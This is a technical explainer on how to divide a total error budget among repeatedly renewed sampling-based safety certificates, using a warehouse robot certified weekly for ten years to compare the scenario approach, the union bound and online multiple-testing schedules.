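# Confidence budgets for safety certificates that are renewed over a long deployment

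## What a certificate promises and three ways it can fail

A sampling-based safety certificate is a statement that engineers compute from random test situations, for example that a controller will break its constraint in at most one situation in a hundred. A controller is the rule, usually software, that turns a machine's measurements into actions. A constraint is a condition the machine has to respect, such as a minimum distance from people. Random test situations can be unrepresentative, so there is a small chance that the statement is false. Engineers can make that chance tiny for a single certificate, but a machine that works for years in a changing place needs many certificates, and each brings its own small chance of error. The operator then has to decide how large a total chance of error to accept, which is called the confidence budget, and how to divide it among the certificates.

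The example throughout is a warehouse robot that carries goods between shelves and packing stations. It must keep a fixed clearance from people and shelving during each run. A "situation" is one run with everything that distinguishes it from other runs, such as the load, the route, the state of the floor, and where people walk. The operator certifies the robot every week for ten years, which makes 520 certificates. Each certificate is a claim that the chance of a violation in one run is at most ε = 0.01. The operator also wants the chance that any of the 520 was false on the day of issue to be at most δ = 0.01. ε and δ measure different things and are equal here only by choice.

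Control engineers also use the word "certificate" in another sense. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes barrier certificates, which are functions of a machine's state, similar to the Lyapunov functions used to prove stability. If such a function satisfies certain inequalities, and one of its level sets separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, then a machine without randomness can never reach the unsafe states. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) combines the two senses by fitting a barrier function to samples and then attaching a sampling guarantee to it. From here on, "certificate" refers only to the statement, not the function.

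### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005 and 2006, produces a controller and its certificate from the same data. The designer has d adjustable numbers (gains, speeds, braking distances) and wants the cheapest or fastest setting that, ideally, satisfies a constraint in every situation that could arise. Each situation adds a constraint, and there are usually infinitely many. In *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) draw N situations at random and solve the design problem with only those N constraints.

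This sounds reckless, and the theory exists to show how reckless it is. Write V for the violation probability, or risk, of the finished design: the chance that it breaks its constraint in one fresh situation. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for convex problems

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

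where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail: the chance of at most d − 1 violations in N independent trials when each trial has probability ε of one. If the designer picks N large enough to bring this sum down to β or less, the certificate follows. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, the risk of the design is at most ε.

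The bound depends on d because a convex problem with d variables has at most d "supporting" constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution. If it has exactly d, the design depends only on those d samples, and the other N − d serve as a test that it passed. A design with risk α passes that test with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). Any d of the N samples could be the supporting ones, so there are C(N, d) equally likely cases, and their probabilities must add up to one. This holds for every N only if a design from d samples alone has risk at most α with probability α^d. Integrating over α from ε to 1 then gives the binomial tail exactly. Problems with fewer supporting samples can only do better, so for them the tail is an upper bound.

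Campi and Garatti give a geometric example. They draw 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown distribution and find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all, which is a problem with three variables. The chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is about 10⁻⁵. An earlier bound put the same chance at "no more than 48.4", which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

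The theorem requires no knowledge of the distribution, but it has other conditions. The samples must be independent draws from the distribution that the machine will face. The problem must be convex in the design variables, so any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Every sampled problem must have exactly one solution, although a tie-breaking rule can select one if there are several. The convexity condition rules out most neural-network controllers. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the approach to non-convex problems and to decisions that do not come from optimisation.

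Independent samples are hard to get. Two robot runs ten minutes apart are not independent if they share the same crowd and the same misplaced pallet. Samari and colleagues point out that independent samples require separate trajectories, which are slow and expensive to collect on a real machine, so the approach mainly suits simulators. A certificate from a simulator applies to the warehouse only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

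### Two different probabilities

The levels ε and β both limit probabilities, and readers new to the subject often confuse them. ε limits the share of all the robot's possible runs that may end in a violation, while β limits the share of all the samples the engineers might have drawn that would have led them to a false certificate. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) distinguishes the two by what is still random. Before the engineers draw the sample, the risk V is itself random because the design depends on the sample. After the draw, the design is settled and V is a fixed but unknown number.

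Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) illustrated this with a simulation in *The scenario approach*. They drew 1,000 data sets of N = 100 points each, fitted a strip with three variables to each one, and computed every strip's true risk, which was possible because they had chosen the distribution themselves. The risks were spread around an average of 3/(N + 1), or about 3%. None of the 1,000 exceeded 11%, and the exact chance of exceeding it is β = 7.73 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer with 100 points can therefore state a risk of at most ε = 0.11, with probability β of being wrong, although the typical strip's risk is several times lower. When they repeated the simulation with a quite different distribution, the risks followed the same curve.

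Making β much smaller adds relatively few samples, because β enters the sample size only through a logarithm. In the 2009 tutorial, Campi and colleagues design a compensator, a device that cancels a measured disturbance, for a system whose parameters are uncertain. Their problem has three variables, and setting ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ requires 5,206 samples. They treat such a β as zero for practical purposes and suggest that even 10⁻²⁰ would be feasible. The calculation is correct, but β covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. It assumes that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, and the chance that this assumption fails is far greater than 10⁻²⁰.

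Notation varies across the literature. Campi and Garatti write δ for the uncertain situation itself, and other authors write δ for what is β here.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest certificate needs no optimisation and no convexity. The engineers fix the controller first, then run it in N fresh, independent situations, and issue the certificate only if it passes every one. The derivation takes two lines:

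If the true risk V is above ε, the controller passes one trial with probability 1 − V < 1 − ε.

A system that fails each trial with probability V > ε passes all N independent trials with probability (1 − V)^N < (1 − ε)^N. Any N with (1 − ε)^N ≤ β therefore keeps the chance of a false certificate at or below β.

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives a slightly more general form of the result, for the worst performance seen in N trials. Setting d = 1 in the scenario bound gives the same formula, because only the first term of the sum remains. For the robot, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01 require 459 clean runs, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01.

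The first line of the derivation holds only if the 459 runs played no part in choosing the controller. The scenario theorem allows design and certification on the same data, but the number of runs it requires grows with d.

β limits the chance, before the runs take place, that a controller with too high a risk gets a certificate. That chance is close to β only when the risk is just over the allowed level, and it falls quickly as the risk rises. A controller with a true risk of 0.02 passes all 459 runs with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and one with a true risk of 0.05 does so with a probability of about 6 in 100 billion. β does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. If every controller tested had a risk of 0.02, few would pass, but every certificate issued would be false.

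### Wrong, expired, or simply unlucky

Suppose the robot hits a shelf on a Thursday, three days after it received its weekly certificate. The certificate may have been wrong from the start. The true risk was already above 1% on Monday, but the robot passed all 459 test runs because they happened to include few of the awkward crossings where it struggles. β limits the chance of this failure, and the engineers can make it rarer by drawing more samples. They cannot detect it on the day, because a misleading sample looks just like a good one.

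The certificate may also have expired because conditions changed. On Monday the risk really was below 1%. On Wednesday pickers started using the robot's main aisle, and the risk rose to 3%. Ten times as many test runs on Monday would not have helped, because they would all have taken place under Monday's conditions. The operator can either renew the certificate more often or leave a margin by certifying at a level below the tolerable risk, so that the risk can rise somewhat without becoming intolerable.

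The remaining possibility is that the certificate was true on Monday and still true on Thursday, and the collision was one of the violations it allows. If the robot makes 1,000 runs a week at exactly the permitted 1% risk, it will violate its constraint about 10 times a week and about 5,200 times in ten years, with all 520 certificates correct and current. Samari and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of the scenario approach for safety-critical machines, because it cannot exclude rare but possibly critical violations, and no finite sample brings ε to zero. They point to other methods that can cover every state, using a fine enough grid of samples and a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the constraint function changes between neighbouring states. But the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the space to cover, and Wu and colleagues object that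 the constant is usually unknown for a system whose inner workings are unknown. For most operators the practical answer is a lower ε, or a constraint strict enough that breaking it does little harm, such as one that counts coming within half a metre of a person as a violation, rather than only hitting one.

Only wrong certificates draw on the confidence budget. An operator who works hard to make β tiny gets no protection from drift and no reduction in the violations that ε permits. The operator also cannot tell from the incident log which failure took place, because a single collision is compatible with all three.

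### Why certificates need renewing

Drift is the obvious reason a certificate can fail over a long deployment. Campi and colleagues concede in their 2021 article that the assumption of identically distributed data is often unrealistic overall, but defend it as an acceptable approximation over fairly short time windows. A certificate that relies on this assumption is therefore valid only over similarly short windows. How the environment changes also matters. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) uses a "variation budget" to limit how far the distribution can shift over a given number of periods, and the budget can cover slow change, rare jumps, or a mixture. A warehouse has both, since staff habits shift over months and the shelving layout can change overnight.

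A change to the controller is another reason, because the certificate covered the old version and nobody has measured the new one's risk. The change can also alter the environment. In *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), the distribution of the uncertainty depends on the decision in force, so samples collected before an update may not represent conditions after it. For example, if people learn to keep out of a faster robot's aisle, or to cut in front of a more cautious robot, runs from before the update are poor evidence about the new controller's risk.

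Finally, new data keep arriving, and engineers want to use them. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) builds scenarios from the controller's own prediction errors, and an adaptive version keeps collecting them during operation so that the controller can follow changing noise and disturbances. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) solves a path-planning problem again at every time step as the obstacle moves, and gives recent data more weight. In that simulation, the risk stayed below ε as often as the designers had asked. This is encouraging, but it only shows how often the designs were good enough. The robot's operator set a stricter requirement, that all 520 certificates be true when issued, except with probability δ.

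It is easy to miss how strict that demand is. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier safety method for using the same β at several stages of inference without dividing the confidence budget among them, so the chance of a failure somewhere in the system could exceed β. Weekly certificates raise the same problem over time, because setting β = 0.01 each week does not secure δ = 0.01 for the ten years.

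## How the chance of a wrong certificate grows, and what to guarantee about it

Suppose the operator ignores the total and certifies with β = 0.01 every week. Each certificate then has at least a 99% chance of not being wrong. If errors in different weeks are independent, the chance that all K certificates avoid error is at least (1 − β)^K, so

P(at least one wrong certificate) ≤ 1 − (1 − β)^K.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) gives the same formula for any series of statistical tests. For the robot, the limit is 0.41 after one year, passes one half in week 69 and reaches 0.9946 after 520 weeks. The formula also holds without strict independence, provided each week's chance of error is at most β whatever happened in earlier weeks. Fresh test runs ensure this, even when engineers have changed the controller in response to past results.

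The chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate is at most 0.9946. It gets close to that bound only if the robot's true risk stays just above 1% for all 520 weeks, because a certificate for a safer robot is true, and a much riskier robot almost never passes the test. But the operator can't rule out in advance that the risk will stay just above 1%, so a weekly β of 0.01 guarantees almost nothing over ten years.

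### The union bound

A simpler bound needs no assumption about how the errors relate to each other. Let I_k equal 1 if the k-th certificate is wrong and 0 if it isn't. If at least one certificate is wrong, the sum I_1 + … + I_K is at least 1. If none is wrong, the sum is 0. So the indicator of "some certificate is wrong" never exceeds the sum. Averaging both sides over all the samples the engineers might have drawn gives

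P(at least one wrong certificate) ≤ β_1 + β_2 + … + β_K,

which is Kβ when all the shares are equal. With β = 0.01 and K = 520 the bound is 5.2, which is true of any probability and tells the operator nothing. The bound becomes useful when the operator starts from the total. Setting β = 0.01/520, or about 0.000019, brings the sum down to δ = 0.01.

At that level, the union bound wastes only half a percent of the budget if the errors are independent, since the exact limit is then 0.00995. The bound exceeds the exact limit because it counts a deployment twice when two of its certificates are wrong. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of certificates, and both members of a pair are wrong with probability at most β², so the excess is at most about (Kβ)²/2. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) surveys methods for testing hypotheses one after another, including one that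 uses independence to recover this excess, and reports that the gain is usually minor.

The union bound is looser when certificates share data. Suppose the operator makes 115 test runs a week and bases each week's certificate on the 460 runs from the last four weeks. Consecutive certificates share three quarters of their runs, so a lucky stretch tends to produce several wrong certificates in a row. If the robot's risk stays just above 1%, each certificate has a chance of about 0.0098 of being wrong. The chance that at least one of 52 certificates is wrong is then about 0.30, compared with 0.40 for separate data and 0.51 from the union bound. If all the errors coincided, the chance of at least one would be no more than β. The union bound is exact when the errors never coincide.

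The bound is also loose when the true risk is well below ε. In statistical terms, issuing a certificate means rejecting the hypothesis that the risk is above ε, and a wrong certificate is a false rejection. Only a true hypothesis can be falsely rejected. *Control of the mean number of false discoveries, Bonferroni and stability* (Gordon, Glazko and colleagues, 2007) uses this to tighten the bound. If m₀ of the m hypotheses are true, the sum shrinks to m₀/m of its nominal value. A robot whose risk exceeds 1% in only 20 of the 520 weeks uses at most 20/520 of the budget, but the operator doesn't know which weeks those are, or how many.

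For controllers designed with the scenario approach, the real chance of a false certificate is further below β when fewer samples than variables determine the design. With three variables, ε = β = 0.01 requires 838 samples. If a single sample always determines the design, the real chance of a false certificate is 0.99^838, or about 0.0002, which is 45 times smaller than β.

### How many certificates will be wrong

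The same argument also limits the number of wrong certificates. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whatever the dependence, so

expected number of wrong certificates ≤ β_1 + β_2 + … + β_K.

With a weekly β of 0.01, the expected number of wrong certificates over ten years is 5.2. Gordon and colleagues call this quantity the per-family error rate, a term they trace to the statistician John Tukey. Tukey noted that this rate is almost equal to the chance of at least one error when both are small. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) states that the average error rate per test is never more than the chance of at least one error, which is never more than the expected number of errors.

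The same average can come from very different outcomes. An expected 5.2 wrong certificates might mean about five in a typical deployment, or 520 in one deployment out of a hundred and none in the other ninety-nine. Dependence between tests can increase the spread of outcomes. When Gordon and colleagues simulated tests on 1,255 genes, the standard deviation of the number of real effects detected was about five times as large with a correlation of 0.4 between genes as with independent genes.

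### Errors that no β covers

An operator should worry most about the bad history, in which every certificate is wrong, and sampling luck is unlikely to cause it. New samples are drawn each week, so a misleading sample in March doesn't affect the sample in April. But an error in the simulator affects every week's samples. If the simulator leaves out the way people cut corners at the end of a shift, all 520 certificates can be false even though each β is computed correctly.

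Let q be the chance that some assumption behind the certificates fails. Then the chance of at least one wrong certificate is at most q + β_1 + … + β_K. If q is 5%, for example, cutting the sum of the β's from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this bound from 6% to just over 5%. Past that point, the operator gains more by checking the simulator against real runs than by using it to lower the β's further.

Dependent samples weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Robertson and colleagues point out that slight flaws are tolerable, because if every test's error chance exceeds its stated level by a small factor, the overall guarantee weakens by the same factor. But dependence can make that factor large. Suppose the robot makes its 459 test runs in batches of about ten, and the runs in each batch, which share the same crowd and floor, either all succeed or all fail. The operator then has only 46 independent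 trials. A robot with a risk just above 1% passes with probability 0.99^46, or 0.63, although the certificate states 0.01. A robot with a risk of 5% passes more than 9% of the time. The flaw recurs every week because the test protocol stays the same.

Engineers make a wrong certificate even more likely when they tune a controller against the simulator that certifies it. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which a generator proposes candidates and a verifier that is easy to run stands in for a true check that is harder to run. The generator adapts to the verifier's past scores, so it can find bad candidates that the verifier accepts, and these false acceptances accumulate. The paper's solution allows any dependence within a search, but it needs a log of earlier searches that records the true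 result for each candidate. For the robot, the equivalent would be a set of real warehouse runs to compare with the simulator's predictions.

### Permitted violations add up separately

Even if every certificate is true, violations can still occur at the rate ε allows. If the risk is exactly 1% per mission, the chance of at least one violation in 520 independent missions is 1 − 0.99^520, or 99.5%. This matches the earlier number only because ε and β are both 0.01 in the example. At 1,000 missions a week, the robot completes 520 in less than four days.

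If there is no drift, the chance of any violation over n missions is at most δ + nε, which combines the two kinds of accumulation. Holding nε to 0.01 over 520 missions requires an ε of about 0.000019, and a single zero-failure test at that level with β = 0.01 takes about 239,000 clean runs. Presenting δ = 0.01 as a 99% chance of ten years without an accident is therefore a serious misreading.

### Choosing what to guarantee

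One of several possible guarantees is that the probability of any certificate ever being wrong is at most δ. The table applies five guarantees to the robot's 520 weekly certificates. Its third column gives the upper limit on the expected number of wrong certificates over the ten years.

| Guarantee | Weekly β | Expected number wrong | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate ever wrong, except with probability 0.01 | 0.000019 | 0.01 | Irreversible |
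| Expected number wrong at most 1 | 0.0019 | 1 | Adds up, each error costing about the same |
| Expected share wrong among those issued at most 0.01 | Close to 0.01 if nearly all pass | About 5 | Small and repairable |
| Expected number wrong at most 0.01, with older certificates discounted by 1% a week | 0.0001 | 0.05 | Fades with time |
| A fresh budget of 0.01 each year | 0.00019 | 0.1 | Accepted year by year, as under an annual licence |

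#### No certificate ever wrong

Statisticians call the chance of at least one false rejection the familywise error rate. Limiting this rate makes sense for a robot that could crush someone, because later correct certificates can't make up for that. Keeping the rate low requires a very small β for each certificate.

The usual way to secure this guarantee is alpha-spending, in which the operator divides the total error budget into shares and assigns one to each test. The name comes from α, the letter statisticians use for what is β here. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that this works however the tests depend on one another but is generally conservative. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) adds that equal shares require a known maximum number of tests. With equal shares, no budget remains after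 the last planned test, so an operator who keeps the robot for an eleventh year has none for further tests.

If nobody knows how long the deployment will last, the shares have to shrink towards zero, because infinitely many of them must add up to a finite total. In *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) named the state in which so little budget remains that testing is effectively over "alpha-death". *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) formalizes this by showing that when the shares fall as a power of the test's number and the real effects have a fixed size, the expected number of discoveries stays finite however many tests are run.

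For the robot, alpha-death means that even a perfect test result is no longer enough to certify it. An operator with time for at most 1,500 runs a week can reach a β no smaller than 0.99^1500, or about 0.0000003. If the total is 0.01 and the k-th share is proportional to 1/k², the required β is below that limit from week 147 on.

Evidence from other fields suggests that alpha-spending can miss most real effects. Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests with a total error level of 0.05, and alpha-spending found fewer than a fifth of the real effects. They also applied it to 172,328 tests from a database on the effects of switching off individual mouse genes, where it detected 795 effects. Four less strict methods designed for a stream of tests detected between 8,517 and 14,268. In those cases, though, the amount of data behind each test was already fixed. The robot's operator can make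 more runs, and the number needed depends only logarithmically on β, so alpha-death happens late and the operator can predict it.

*Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* describes adaptive spending, a method by Tian and Ramdas that slows the use of the budget by aiming to draw on it only for hypotheses that are true. The operator would then draw on the budget only in the weeks when the robot was too risky, which would recover the slack that Gordon and colleagues identified. The proof requires independent tests, so the guarantee would not cover certificates that share data.

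#### A limited number wrong

An operator who can tolerate some wrong certificates can limit their expected number instead. Gordon and colleagues argue that the union bound is considered strict because people usually set its total close to zero. With a total of 0.6, the bound guarantees only a 40% chance of no errors, which is too weak to be useful. But it also limits the expected number of errors to 0.6, which is still a demanding standard for 40,000 tests. Because the total limits an expected number, it can even exceed 1.

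*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* recommends controlling the expected number of errors when the aim is to have as few as possible, and the familywise rate when further errors matter less once one has occurred. If a wrong certificate typically leads to a few hundred dollars of broken goods, the expected number translates into an expected cost. If it could lead to a death that ends the whole programme, the first error matters most, so the familywise rate fits better. Controlling the expected number also limits the chance of many errors. If the expected number is at most 1, the chance of ten or more wrong certificates is at most one in ten, whatever the dependence between them.

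#### A limited share wrong

We can't tell from any of this how many of the issued certificates are false. Weinstein and Ramdas (2019) give an example with new drugs in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*. A team tests one drug a week and reports a 99% confidence interval for its effect only when the measured effect is more than 3 standard errors above zero. If every drug is a placebo, every interval the team reports is wrong, because the interval extends only 2.58 standard errors either side of the measured effect and so excludes the true effect, which is zero. Certificates are open to the same selection effect, since operators publish the passes and not the failures.

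The false discovery rate addresses this. It is the expected value of

(number of wrong certificates) / (number of certificates issued),

with the fraction set to zero if there are none. The version for confidence intervals is called the false coverage rate. Statisticians could already control it for a batch of intervals, and Weinstein and Ramdas do so for intervals reported one after another over time. It is the closest match to certificates, because a certificate is an interval for the risk that runs from 0 to ε.

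Foster and Stine proposed the first method for a stream of tests in 2008, although it controls a modified false discovery rate, the expected number of false rejections divided by the expected number of rejections. Their method, alpha-investing, starts with an error budget, uses some of it on each test and adds some back with each rejection. Later methods, including LORD, require that the sum of the test levels used so far, divided by the number of rejections so far (or by 1 if there are none), stay at or below the target. Each new certificate after the first raises the denominator and so allows a larger sum of levels, which means alpha-death need not occur.

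The rule is very lenient for a robot that passes nearly every week. After k certificates, the levels may sum to nearly 0.01k, so each level can be close to 0.01. This is roughly the same as the uncorrected weekly test, which allows up to 5.2 expected errors. The rule becomes strict only when few certificates pass.

A worse problem for safety is that a method of this kind gains budget for every rejection, true or false, because, as Xu and Ramdas (2021) stress in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, the tester never learns which rejections were correct. Ramdas and colleagues call the consequence "piggybacking", in which a run of early successes allows a run of later mistakes. They simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which most were not, and the share of false discoveries rose sharply after the change. If a robot had five good years and then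 became dangerous because the warehouse layout changed, the operator would have the most budget, and so the most lenient test, just when the danger began.

The proofs also need stronger assumptions than the union bound does. According to *e-GAI* (2025), the guarantees for alpha-investing methods hold only under independence or a particular form of positive dependence, which is rare in practice, and a method that allows any dependence is conservative. One general correction divides the level of the T-th test by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues object in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) that this drives the levels to zero in the long run. For the robot, however, the divisor is only about 6.8 by certificate 520, which is acceptable when β enters through a logarithm.

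Xu and Ramdas show that controlling the false discovery rate at every date fixed in advance doesn't guarantee control at a date chosen because of the results, such as a review the operator calls after a bad month. To cover such dates, they limit the expected value of the highest share of false discoveries ever reached. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) describes this criterion as stronger than both older versions of the rate. An operator could also limit the chance that the share ever exceeds a threshold such as 15%.

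A typical deployment may also have too few certificates for these methods to help much. Robertson and colleagues find that they help most with more than 1,000 tests. In a prostate cancer trial with seven completed treatment comparisons and a planned maximum of 20, alpha-spending identified one effective treatment and an improved version of LORD identified none.

#### Discounting the past

Ramdas and colleagues proposed a false discovery rate with decaying memory to fix piggybacking. It counts both false rejections and total rejections with weights that shrink by a constant factor per step, so older tests count less. With a factor of 0.99 a week, a certificate from a year ago counts 59% as much as a new one, and one from ten years ago counts about 0.5% as much. In their simulation, the same factor smoothed out most of the spike in false discoveries.

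The original method could still run out of budget after a long stretch without rejections. Ramdas and colleagues suggested that the tester then abstain until earlier tests count for little, and start again. Rebjock and colleagues object that there is no proof that the error rate stays under control after such a restart, and that the tester can't act on evidence during the pause, even if it is very strong. For the robot, a pause means standing still or working without a certificate. Rebjock and colleagues' version keeps every test level above a fixed minimum, however long ago the last rejection was. In simulated streams of 20,000 observations with very rare anomalies, it kept detecting them while the standard methods stopped, but it also raised more false alarms.

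Discounting also works for the expected number of wrong certificates. If certificates lose 1% of their weight each week, a constant β gives a discounted total of at most β(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100β. Setting β = 0.0001 keeps this total at most 0.01 forever, however the errors depend on one another, and without giving later certificates smaller shares of the budget. The undiscounted total keeps growing, to 0.05 after ten years and 0.26 after fifty. Discounting is therefore reasonable for late deliveries, which hardly matter a year later, but makes little sense for injuries.

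#### A fresh budget each year

Ramdas and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, resetting the process at fixed times such as the start of a calendar year or a financial quarter. With yearly resets, the robot's operator would divide 0.01 among each year's 52 certificates rather than among 520, and could continue indefinitely. The chance of at least one wrong certificate would be at most 1% in any year and at most 10% in ten years. This suits an operator whose insurer or regulator also works year by year. The dates have to be fixed beforehand, because if the operator could reset whenever the budget ran low, the 1% yearly limit would no longer hold.

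Whichever total the operator chooses, some errors can count for more than others. Ramdas and colleagues give each test a penalty weight. A certificate for weeks when school groups visit the warehouse might have a weight of 5, so a wrong one would use up five times as much of the allowance as one with a weight of 1.

### Does only the current certificate matter?

A sceptic could reject confidence budgets altogether. In the sixth year of deployment, the people in the warehouse need to know whether this week's certificate is true. The earlier ones are out of date and the later ones don't exist yet. The chance that this one is wrong is at most β however many others there are, so it seems odd to demand more test runs today because the robot will still be working in 2035. Robertson and colleagues expect a similar complaint in technology companies, where a product team may not accept that other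 teams' experiments should determine how strict its own test is. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* accepts the uncorrected error rate as the right one for a single planned comparison.

The objection holds for someone who visits the warehouse once, but not for a picker who works there for ten years and relies on all 520 certificates in turn, or for an operator who has to answer for every one of them. An injury allowed by a wrong certificate in year two can last long after that certificate expires. When harm is irreversible, the relevant chance is that it ever happens, which depends on the whole sequence of certificates. If the operator can repair the harm within the week, there is a good case for the uncorrected test.

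A better argument for leniency is that a certificate counts as wrong even if the true risk is 1.01%, an excess that hardly matters. The uncorrected weekly test is much better at catching risks well above 1%. A robot with a risk of 2% rarely passes all 459 runs, so the chance that any of 520 certificates is issued to a robot with a risk of 2% or more is at most 0.05. For a risk of 5% or more, it is at most 3 in 100 million. The uncorrected tests also give the operator a ten-year guarantee. A robot with a risk above 2.34% passes any one of them with a probability below 0.01/520, so by the union bound there is at least a 99% chance that no certificate in ten years is issued to a robot with a risk above 2.34%. An operator who can accept that figure needs no extra runs, but one who needs 1% has to make the β's smaller.

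## Dividing the error budget among certificates

An operator who needs the 1% figure itself must keep the sum of the shares β_1, β_2, … at or below δ. Before deployment, the operator picks a spending schedule, which assigns each certificate its share. When certificate k is due, the engineers look up β_k, work out how many test runs will keep the chance of a false certificate at or below β_k, and carry out that many new runs. In the simplest version, a test uses up its share whether the robot passes or fails.

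If the operator knows the number of certificates K, equal shares of δ/K require the fewest clean runs in total. The number of clean runs needed for a certificate grows with ln(1/β_k), so the total is smallest when the product of the shares is largest, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. For the robot, each share is about 1.9×10⁻⁵.

### Schedules without an end

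For a deployment without a planned end, giving the kth certificate a share of δ/k exceeds the total error budget δ, since the first two shares add up to 1.5δ. Dividing every share by a constant only delays this, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8 and the eight terms after those.

Shares that fall a little faster keep the total within δ. The sum of 1/k² is π²/6, so shares of 6δ/(π²k²) add up to exactly δ. Shares of δ/2^k do too. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses δ/(2.11(k+1)ln²(k+1)) for a controller that keeps starting new safety tests, where 2.11 is approximately the sum of 1/(n ln²n) from n = 2 onwards. The table compares these schedules for δ = 0.01 with equal shares and with shares proportional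 to 1/k^1.1.

| Schedule | 1st share | 10th share | 52nd share | 520th share | Budget left after 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, δ/520 | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | None |
| Inverse-square, 6δ/(π²k²) | 6.1×10⁻³ | 6.1×10⁻⁵ | 2.2×10⁻⁶ | 2.2×10⁻⁸ | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic, δ/(2.11(k+1)ln²(k+1)) | 4.9×10⁻³ | 7.5×10⁻⁵ | 5.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.3×10⁻⁷ | 8% |
| Exponent 1.1, δ/(10.59k^1.1) | 9.4×10⁻⁴ | 7.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 9.7×10⁻⁷ | 51% |
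| Halving, δ/2^k | 5.0×10⁻³ | 9.8×10⁻⁶ | 2.2×10⁻¹⁸ | 3×10⁻¹⁵⁹ | Practically none |

All the endless schedules give larger shares of the budget to earlier certificates. The inverse-square schedule gives 61% of the whole budget to the first one. Certificates get more than an equal share for the first nine renewals under the halving schedule, the first 17 under the inverse-square schedule and the first 23 under the logarithmic schedule. For the rest of the ten years, the operator needs stricter tests than equal shares would require, because an endless schedule keeps some budget for later certificates.

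How much stricter later certificates become depends on the schedule. The operator with time for at most 1,500 runs a week would have to stop at week 16 with halving, at week 147 with the inverse-square schedule, at week 448 with the logarithmic schedule, and only after more than 30 years with an exponent of 1.1. The 1.1 schedule gives larger shares than the logarithmic one from the tenth certificate until more than 10²⁹ certificates have been issued. After that, the logarithmic shares are larger, because they eventually fall more slowly than those of any power above 1. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* finds the statistical power unconvincing with an exponent of 1.6, because later hypotheses are tested at such low levels, though the robot's engineers can offset this with more runs.

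### Failure functions in control design

In control engineering, these schedules come from single design tasks in which software proposes a controller, tests it on random situations, and revises and retests it if it fails. Nobody knows beforehand how many rounds this will take. Oishi used shares proportional to 1/k² for such a search in 2007, and Dabbene, Shcherbakov and Polyak used 1/k^1.1 in 2010. Alamo and colleagues generalised both schemes under the name "sequential probabilistic validation". They define a failure function μ(k) as any function with values between 0 and 1 whose sum over all k is at most 1, and they set β_k = δμ(k).

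The proof again uses the union bound. The engineers choose the number of runs in round k so that a candidate with risk above ε passes with probability at most δμ(k), and these probabilities sum to at most δ over all rounds.

Alamo and colleagues assume that all rounds draw their situations from the same distribution, but their argument for round k uses only the runs made in round k. It therefore also covers weekly certificates in a changing warehouse, provided each week's runs reflect that week's conditions. The candidate may depend on anything from earlier rounds, but Alamo and colleagues rule out reusing samples, so each round needs new runs.

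As the shares β_k fall, the tests get longer, and a longer test that permits no failures rejects more good controllers. In an example by Alamo and colleagues, the best possible design violates its constraint in 7.4% of situations, the specification allows 10%, and δ is 10⁻⁴. With the 1.1 schedule and no permitted failures, the chance that no design passes in a million rounds is more than 98%. To address this, they permit more failures, in larger samples, as the rounds go on. The failure function stays the same, because the proof only requires each test to stay within its own limit.

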